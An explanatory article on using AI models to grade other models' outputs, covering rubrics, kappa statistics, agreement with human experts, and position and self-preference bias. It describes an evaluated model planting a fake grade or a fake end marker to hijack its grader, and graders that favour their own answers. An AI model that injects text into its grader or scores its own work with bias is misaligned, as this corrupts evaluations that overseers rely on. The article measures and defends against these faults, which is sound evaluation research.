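# Making AI Models Reliable Graders of Other Models' Outputs

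## What model grading is and what Anthropic asked for in 2024

Model grading means using an AI model to score the outputs of an AI model, usually a different one. Developers and researchers test AI models with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a way to score the model's performance on each. A few lines of code can score the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question, but not an essay or a piece of legal advice. For those, whoever runs the evaluation must either pay people to read the answers or prompt a model to read them. The model that does the scoring is called the model grader, and the model it scores is called the evaluated model. The model grader is also called an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

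Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes an example in which an AI agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Suppose the customer's frying pan has arrived broken for the second time, and the evaluated model replies: "That's twice now, and I'm sorry. I've refunded the $80 to your card, and you'll see it within two days." An exact-match test gives this reply zero because it differs from the stored answer. Nearly every good reply would also get zero, because there are thousands of ways to apologise and explain a refund. Looser tests, which OpenAI offers in its developer tools alongside model graders, measure overlap in wording, but they can miss factual errors. Changing "two days" to "ten days" barely affects the overlap, even though it could make the reply false.

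Code can still do part of the job. In Anthropic's example, automatic checks confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and that a refund of at most $100 went through. The model grader judges the rest using a rubric, a set of written criteria: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the refund policy it had looked up.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

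A model grader can be an ordinary model with a particular prompt. *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, gives a typical prompt with slots for the question, the answer, the criterion and the instructions on how to reply. In the refund case, these would hold the customer's message, the model's reply, the three statements, and a request to reason first and finish with a grade. The default grades are C for correct and I for incorrect, with an optional partial credit that counts as half. Inspect then finds the last grade in the grader's text and converts it to a number. If it finds no grade, the answer stays unscored and is left out of the average.

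Suppose that under the refund policy, money takes five to ten days to arrive. The reply promised two, so it fails the third statement. But the grader can detect this only if its prompt includes the policy. By default, Inspect gives the grader the original question and the answer without the conversation in between, so someone has to turn the history on.

Another complication is that the evaluated model writes part of the grader's prompt. Its answer could contain a fake grade, or a fake marker indicating that the answer has ended and new instructions follow. Inspect therefore adds a random code to the markers around each field. It generates the code after the evaluated model has answered, so the model can't forge a marker.

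Many prompts also include a reference answer, which Anthropic's guide to building evaluations calls a "golden answer." The output may have to match it exactly, or the grader may compare the output against it as an example of a perfect answer. Giving the grader such an example can matter more than the choice of grader. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations answer 24 open-ended exam questions and then grade every answer sheet three times. With an explicit rubric, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between graders explained only 0.2%. A panel of six of the strongest models, added as a check, was no more consistent. When Lin stripped down the rubric and removed the official answer, scores rose and the graders' consistency fell from 0.888 to 0.628 on the intraclass correlation,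 where 1 means that graders score the same answers identically.

### Pairwise and pointwise grading

The refund grader works pointwise, which means it scores one answer without comparing it to another, either as pass or fail or on a scale. In pairwise grading, the grader compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. MT-Bench, an influential chatbot benchmark from 2023, used both methods.

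Pairwise grading suits a developer who wants to know which of two versions of a model writes better replies, particularly when nobody can define what a score of seven out of ten means. It is easier to say which of two apologies is warmer than to put a number on warmth. But the grader picks a winner even when both answers are terrible, so the result doesn't show whether either is good enough. The number of verdicts also grows quickly as models are added. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a full comparison on 500 questions takes 22,500 verdicts, or 45,000 if the grader sees each pair in both orders. Pointwise grading of the same answers takes 5,000.

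Pointwise grading suits tasks with a fixed standard. Safety evaluations usually have one, such as whether an answer gave a novice working instructions for something dangerous. But graders may use the scale differently, so that one grader's six is another's eight. One remedy is to show the grader what the numbers mean. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which graded essays by students rather than by an AI model, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 two example essays with suggested scores and the reasons for them, the same ones that human graders had trained on. They queried the model six times per essay, once for each of five rubric dimensions and once for overall quality, so that one score wouldn't influence the next. Each time, the model wrote a brief justification and then a whole number from 0 to 10.

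Another remedy is to drop the scale. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, includes a grader prompt that allows only "Yes", "No" and "Not applicable". The grader must explain its reasoning, then say whether the response did everything the user explicitly requested, disregarding whether the information is correct. A response full of errors can therefore correctly earn a "Yes", so the result should not be read as a general quality score.

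### The request of July 2024

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) reported that on 1 July 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outside organisations that would build evaluations. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* lists three areas of interest. The first is tests for the company's AI Safety Levels, which determine the safety and security measures it requires for models with particular capabilities. The second is measures of advanced capability and safety. The third, "Infrastructure, tools, and methods for developing evaluations", covers model grading, along with platforms that would let subject experts build evaluations without writing code and trials that compare people's performance with and without access to a model.

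According to Anthropic, models that could more reliably score other models' outputs "using complex rubrics" would "unlock bottlenecks in the current ecosystem". The main obstacle was the lack of a test set "diverse and complicated enough" to assess how reliably models grade. So the company wanted extensive datasets across many domains, each ideally containing questions, "multiple sample answers", a "ground truth" score for every answer, and the rubric used to score them.

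Anthropic was asking for tests of graders, so a well-tuned grading prompt alone would not have met the request. In a dataset like this, each candidate grader gets the same questions, answers and rubric, but not the true scores, and is measured by how close its scores come to them. Each question has several answers so that the grader has to tell a good answer from a middling one on the same task. With only one answer per question, a grader could look good just by spotting which questions are hard. The rubric is included because without it, a disagreement between grader and expert might only mean that they were applying different standards.

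The rest of the announcement shows why this was a bottleneck. Anthropic also wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and longer tasks, and it preferred evaluations with 1,000 or 10,000 items to those with 100. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, grading 10,000 answers takes about 1,670 hours, close to a full working year, and grading the next model takes just as long. RAND, the American research organisation, likewise says in a report on autograders that crude automatic metrics or costly human grading often hold back the evaluation of open-ended tasks.

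As of December 2026, no project funded under this item appears to be public, though some may have been funded. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the application page promised successful applicants a pilot of a few weeks, after which Anthropic would either scale up the work or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Developers could distribute or sell their evaluations elsewhere, but the terms The Stack reported didn't require them to publish.

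Datasets roughly like those requested exist. For one of them, ProfBench, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that experts scored three model responses per task against each criterion in the task's rubric. The same paper also gives a reason not to treat expert scores as unquestioned "ground truth", since a grader that disagrees with an expert is not always wrong. It presents a system that generates rubrics for financial research tasks, and its evaluation found confirmed errors in expert-written rubrics. Three analysts then compared the expert and generated rubrics blind for 45 queries, and each significantly preferred the generated ones. This is modest evidence, because the analysts were in-house and judged the rubrics rather than the scores.

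### Reliability, validity and kappa

Anthropic's item uses "reliability" in the everyday sense of a grader one can trust. In measurement, reliability means only that a grader gives the same score again under the same conditions, while validity means that the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A dataset with true scores mainly tests validity.

A pairwise grader that always picks the answer shown first gives the same verdict every time it sees the same pair. Its reliability is perfect, but it is useless. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, the grader is right half the time, the same as a coin flip. Repeating the test would expose a coin flip, because the verdicts would change, but it would never expose this grader. Swapping the order of the two answers would, because the grader would then pick the other answer.

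Real graders can have a milder form of this fault, called position bias. They can also have others, such as self-preference, where a grader scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, makes self-preference easy to introduce by accident, because it uses the evaluated model as the grader if the user doesn't name one. Lin's consistency figures can't rule out such faults, since graders that share a blind spot will agree closely with one another.

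Code-based checks can also be repeatable but wrong. Anthropic reports that a flight-booking test marked its model Claude Opus 4.5 as failing when it found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

Reliability still matters, because a grader that passes an answer in one run and fails the same answer in another must be wrong once. Inspect normally runs graders on the model provider's default settings, which often include some randomness in word choice, so borderline answers can change grade between runs. Setting the randomness to zero helps, though UK AISI warns that some disagreement can remain. Inspect can also have several models grade independently and take the majority verdict, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes but doesn't correct errors that most of the models make.

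To check validity, an evaluator compares the grader's verdicts with expert labels, meaning scores from qualified humans. Anthropic asks for this in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for a later grant programme, without saying which measure of agreement to use. The obvious one is raw agreement, the share of items on which grader and expert give the same verdict. It can flatter a grader badly. Suppose both have marked the same 100 answers:

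| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| **Grader fails** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 75 passes and 10 fails, so raw agreement is 85%. But both pass most answers, and two raters who do that will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

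Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The grader passes 85% of answers and the expert 80%, so by chance they would both pass 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of them and both fail 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, which makes p_e 0.71. With p_o at 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29, or about 0.48. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so this grader is a little under halfway from chance to perfect.

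The table shows that the grader passed 10 of the 20 answers that the expert failed. A grader that passed every answer would reach 80% raw agreement on this set, only five points lower than this grader, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If the grader and the expert have the same 15 disagreements but agree on 45 passes and 40 fails, raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.70. The grader makes as many mistakes as before, but because the set has more bad answers, it is less likely to agree with the expert by chance. Two kappas from different datasets therefore aren't directly comparable unless the pass rates are similar. A kappa published without the underlying table also doesn't show whether the grader's errors were mostly bad answers passed or good answers failed.

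## Comparisons of model graders with human experts

The best-known evidence for model grading comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers wrote 80 questions on subjects from roleplay to maths, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. The paper calls these people experts, but they were mostly graduate students voting on general questions, not specialists in each subject.

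To measure agreement, the researchers took a random question and a random person who had voted on it, and checked whether that person and the grader gave the same verdict. For agreement among humans, they took two different people. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, and if its verdict changed, they counted it as a tie. The results for the first question of each pair were:

| | Ties kept | Ties dropped |
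|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with humans | 66% | 85% |
| Humans with each other | 63% | 81% |
| Two random graders | 33% | 50% |

The famous 85% figure, in the right-hand column, is how often GPT-4 and a person agreed when both picked a winner. Excluding ties removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. It also removed most of the roughly 460 disagreements, since in about 330 of them one side declared a tie and the other picked a winner. GPT-4 agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other whether or not ties are included, because including them lowers both rates by about the same amount.

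Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement nearer 70%.

GPT-4 may not have been wrong every time it disagreed with people. When people whose votes differed from GPT-4's were shown its reasoning, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may only have been persuasive.

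A model grader that usually agrees with people can still be wrong. In a test on ten maths questions, each graded twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then included its solution in the grading prompt, failures fell to 3 of 20.

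### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued that people short of time may prefer an answer that is longer or sounds more plausible, so human votes are a poor standard for hard questions. Their test, *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, labelled by checking the answers against known solutions. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, so a grader gets little help from differences in style. In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

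Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 graders from nine providers on both benchmarks and on RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the graders' kappas ran from 0.376 to 0.511. On JudgeBench they ran from 0.271 to 0.875, a spread four and a half times as wide, and on RewardBench from 0.616 to 0.898. Seven of the graders show the main patterns:

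| Grader | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) | Position bias | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.094 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.057 | 0.954 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.125 | 0.988 |
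| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.192 | 0.992 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 12 places higher. Across the three benchmarks, 11 of the 21 graders moved by at least four places, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three.

Some of this movement is noise, because neighbouring graders on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average, and with 2,391 comparisons a kappa can easily shift by 0.014 depending on which pairs are in the set. But noise can't explain Llama's fall. Llama predicts people's preferences about as well as the best graders do, yet it is poor at spotting which of two similar answers is wrong. Someone who picked Llama to mark maths because of its MT-Bench score would have chosen badly.

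The last two columns, both measured on MT-Bench, cover faults that agreement scores can hide. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works for more than two raters and for numerical scales. Here it compares a grader with itself over three to five runs. Position bias is the difference between one half and the share of wins given to the response shown first, when the grader sees every pair in both orders. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

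Qwen was both the most repeatable and the most biased of the 17 graders tested for repeatability. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also repeatable and biased, but less so. Both are real but less extreme examples of the grader that always picks the first answer.

However, the bias scores may also reflect how often a grader declares a tie, which isn't position bias. Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was reversed. Even if every change favoured the same slot, that slot's share of wins could shift by only about 0.095, half the published score. The rate of changed verdicts is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion. On JudgeBench, it was 36.7% for Qwen and 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

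Norman and colleagues turned off or minimised the graders' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison even. This probably matters most on JudgeBench, where finding the error takes work, so the scores there may understate how well the same models can grade with reasoning on.

### Testing the "kappa deflation" claim

The study's main finding is that every grader's raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, a gap Norman and colleagues call "kappa deflation". They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well graders can tell good answers from bad, because it includes agreement that happens by chance.

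The numbers don't fully support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If both figures described the same verdicts, the formula for kappa would give the level of chance agreement:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.69

The paper itself puts chance agreement at about one third, on the grounds that MT-Bench labels are evenly divided between "A", "B" and "tie". With chance agreement at one third, raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as in the earlier example of 100 pass-or-fail answers, although the paper says they raise it.

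Dropping ties probably accounts for about half of the 34-point gap between raw agreement and kappa, and correcting for chance accounts for the other half. Norman and colleagues exclude every pair that humans called a tie from raw agreement, but their kappa appears to include those pairs. If it does, and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67% with ties kept, nearly the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023.

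RewardBench is a useful check because its labels have no ties. When two labels are equally common, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the error rate. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 6.0% of RewardBench pairs, and its gap was about 6 points, as expected.

JudgeBench has no tied labels either, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) and a clearly lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Two graders this accurate on the same pairs should have almost the same chance agreement, so the two measures probably cover different sets of verdicts here too. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, but both measures show a wide gap between strong and weak graders.

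The advice to report kappa is sound, but nobody should subtract 35 points from a published agreement figure. The first thing to check is whether the figure includes ties, which remain difficult for graders. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve graders on 2,205 pairs in seven languages and included ties. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human label 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 66.0%, partly because people called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie.

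The same arithmetic helps explain why MT-Bench separates graders so poorly. Human agreement of 63% on the first question and 67% on the follow-up corresponds to kappas of roughly 0.44 and 0.50. The 21 graders' kappas fall on both sides of that range. Once a grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, human votes can't show much about whether it is better than another grader.

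### Scoring against expert rubrics

MT-Bench and JudgeBench ask which of two answers is better. Anthropic's 2024 request was for graders that can apply a complex rubric to a single answer, and a RAND study tested this more directly. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt with the task, the rubric, the scale and the answer.
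- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed.
- **List of items:** the grader checks each required item in a separate call, and the results are added up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- **DSPy optimisation:** software searches for the prompt wording that gives the lowest error on a set of practice answers.

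The graders were five models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations. They were tested on four datasets with human scores. PERSUADE has 235 essays by school students. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, scored by how far the model complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each graded by three PhD biologists against a list of up to 22 items. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, each graded by one biologist.

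The error measure is the average distance between the grader's score and the expert score, as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of 0.12 is about 0.6 of a point. GPT-4.1, the strongest grader overall, had these errors:

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
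| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| DSPy optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric performed best overall, mainly because it never failed badly. Several of the other methods did about as well on essays and biology answers but much worse on HarmBench and TwistDNA.

Dev and colleagues suggest that the rewritten rubrics added noise, and that decomposition and DSPy adapted too closely to their practice answers. One model had written those answers and another had scored them, so they may not have resembled the real ones. On TwistDNA, four of the five graders had exactly the same error after DSPy optimisation, which suggests that the new prompt led all four to give the same scores whatever the record contained. A simpler reason to expect the plain rubric to do well is that it is the standard the human graders applied,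 and any rewriting risks changing it.

Smaller models given long lists were the exception. On BioTAQ, checking items one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini also improved, but their gains could be due to chance.

The report's summary says that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This reduction is relative to weaker graders using the same kind of prompt: GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA, and Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, on HarmBench. It therefore shows the benefit of using a stronger model, not the benefit of the simpler method over the other four.

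The study also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants graded the 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower on the essays and 1.5 points lower in biology, where the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call this a small preliminary pilot, and three people per dataset are too few to represent non-experts in general. The cost difference is much clearer, since they estimate that GPT-4.1 was over a thousand times cheaper.

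### Physicians as the standard

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, offers a much larger comparison with qualified experts. Physicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether a model's response to a health conversation met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", each of which combines precision (how often physicians agree when the grader gives that verdict) with recall (how often the grader gives that verdict when physicians do). Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

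HealthBench reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. This matches the MT-Bench result, but HealthBench used real specialists and a written criterion for each decision.

A model grader's agreement with physicians on one medical task doesn't carry over to every other. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared graders with physicians on five tasks. On one set of cases, Claude's agreement with the physicians was 82%, compared with 77% among the physicians themselves, but no single unmodified model matched physicians on all five tasks. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three proprietary graders on one set, but on another it gave scores 15 points lower than the physicians did. Correcting its scores on the second set for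 the leniency measured on the first would have moved them further from the physicians' scores.

Agreement with experts also depends on the type of judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement was higher for checking whether statements in hospital summaries were factual (89%) than for judging mental health counselling (73%), where the rubric's language was more subjective.

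### When experts disagree

An expert's label is a less reliable standard if another expert would have given a different one. In HealthBench, two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases could therefore remove some of the disagreement, although most of it remains unexplained.

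When a study uses only a few experts, the choice of expert can decide the result. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged the same 50 responses. One found 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%. All four model graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Compared with the other clinician, the same graders ranged from 4 points stricter to 14 points more lenient.

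In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found that model graders agreed with one another more than with people. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model graders then rated how thorough each step of the reasoning was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the graders and 0.09 among the students. The graders' scores correlated weakly with the students' average score, between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that the graders' ratings followed a pattern shared by models rather than human judgment.

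That may be true, but this study can't establish it. The students' alpha is low partly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but with so little variation, that agreement barely raises alpha. The lack of variation also makes their average a very noisy measure of quality. If we take 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect grader would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Compared with that maximum, 0.33 is fairly good, but 0.16 is still poor.

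The students and the graders also agreed on the ranking of the three prompts used to produce the assessments. The study is a good reason not to treat agreement among graders as proof of validity, but with 22 distinct cases and three students, it is too small to measure how far the graders were from expert opinion.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had a more favourable result in *The Alien Space of Science*. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Each person judged one pair, and five people judged each pair. The grader, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while experts agreed with each other on 58%.

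The 95% confidence interval for the grader's agreement with the experts runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58% agreement with one another. A higher rate than the experts' also wouldn't show that the grader has better judgment, because anyone who sides with the majority will match individual experts more often than they match one another. With five judges per pair and 58% agreement between them, always choosing the majority's favourite would have produced a match rate of 72% to 78%. GPT-5.5 chose the majority's favourite on 8 of the 10 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. The study gives some reason to think that GPT-5.5 is no worse than a typical expert at this task, but ten pairs are too few to show that it is better.

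## Experiments on whether graders favour their own outputs and other irrelevant features

A grader can agree with experts on most answers and still make mistakes that favour its own outputs. This bias skews any ranking that includes the grader, and an overall agreement figure won't show it. Researchers therefore test for self-preference by holding the quality of an answer fixed while changing who wrote it or which model grades it.

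In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied three models on news summaries and found that self-preference correlated with self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own text. The same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler explanation based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's wording is to a model. Graders gave higher scores to more predictable text, whoever had written it. A model's own wording is usually predictable to it, so the model could favour its own answers without recognising them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, which also points towards familiar wording as the cause.

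A strong model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguished this from bias by using maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is known. Żatuchin reports that most of the strong graders' preference for their own answers in these tests was justified.

### Testing graders on equally wrong answers

That leaves the cases in which a grader picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even these may not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise the solution either. They start by splitting a grader's bias into two parts:

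Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Accuracy (Acc) is the share of questions on which the grader's own answer is better than the rival answer. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is how often the grader picks its own answer when that answer is better, and illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is how often it does so when that answer is worse.

Suppose a grader compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions. Its own answer is better on 60 of them (Acc = 0.6), and it picks that answer 54 times (LSP = 0.9). Its own answer is worse on the other 40, but the grader still picks that answer 16 times (ILSP = 0.4). In total it picks its own answer 70 times, which is 10 more than the number of times that answer is better, so the bias is 10/100 = 0.10. The formula gives the same result, 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

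The two kinds of error can cancel out. If the grader had picked its own answer in only 44 of the cases where that answer was better, it would have chosen itself 60 times in total, and the bias would be 0 despite 16 undeserved wins. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

But an ILSP of 0.4 doesn't prove favouritism, since a grader that flipped a coin would have an ILSP of 0.5. A grader favours itself if it picks its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. To test this, the researchers took each question where the grader's answer lost, found another model's answer that also lost, and had the grader compare it with the same winning answer. If the grader picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and another model's wrong answers 35% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points depends on who wrote them.

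They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. The results varied widely:

| Grader | Test | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH500 (maths) | 40.8% | −1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
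| GPT-4 | XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

In the paper's results, self-preference remains statistically significant after the control in 51% of experiments (28 of 54), each of which tests one grader on one dataset. The control removes an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, leaving 10.4%. A plain average of the published rows gives a slightly larger cut, about 93%. The abstract makes the two main figures easy to misread. It says that 51% of examples stay statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", as if the surviving cases contained most of the bias.

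Neither figure describes a typical grader well. In the 28 experiments with a significant effect, the excess averages about 10 points, a quarter of the original 41. In the other 26, it averages about −5 points, which lowers the overall average. The excess also tends to be greater for larger models. On MMLU, it rises with each increase in size across the five Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

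A grader may prefer its own wrong answer because the other model gave a different one. If it chose option C on a multiple-choice question, it will naturally find C more convincing than B, whoever argues for it. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer. Averaged over the maths, coding and knowledge tests, Llama 3.3 70B still preferred its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 12 and Qwen2.5 72B by 8. The preference must have come from the wording or reasoning, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

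The large negative result for GPT-4 is less convincing because the other models on that test (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B) were all newer than GPT-4. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

### Why the 2026 studies disagree

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that graders don't generally favour themselves. Of 20 graders, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 penalised them and 3 were close to neutral. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each grader then compared its own answers with equally good ones twice, with the order swapped. A win counted only if the grader chose its own answer both times.

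A grader's bias is how often it picked its own answer minus a baseline, which is how often it consistently picked a designated answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23.

Seven of the 20 graders failed a basic competence check, which required them to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large gap in quality. Results were still mixed among the 13 that passed, with 6 clearly favouring their own outputs, 4 clearly penalising them and 3 near neutral.

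Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences in style, although they say it does. If the designated answer is chosen arbitrarily from the two, the grader will pick it in about half the pairs where its verdict is consistent, whatever its preferences. A grader that prefers long answers would therefore still appear to favour itself if it writes long answers, and to penalise itself if it writes short ones.

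By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight graders favoured their own answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average, and the gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

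These results can conflict with Yang and colleagues' because the two studies use different baselines for a grader's choices. Suppose a model picks its own answer over an equally good rival only 40% of the time, but other graders pick that answer only 20% of the time. The model could count as penalising itself by Yang and colleagues' method, but would count as favouring itself by Ansari and colleagues'. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing answers, but the other graders ranked those answers even lower. The two studies also tested different models.

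Part of the 1.22 positions comes from the ranking method, because each of the other graders pushes the remaining answers down when it moves its own answer up. If that loss falls evenly on the other seven answers, it accounts for about 0.15 positions. The method also can't distinguish favouritism from consistent error. A model that has a medical fact wrong is likely to make the same mistake when answering and when grading, and will then rank its own answer too high. Physicians could help identify such cases, but their review of the answers was incomplete when the study appeared.

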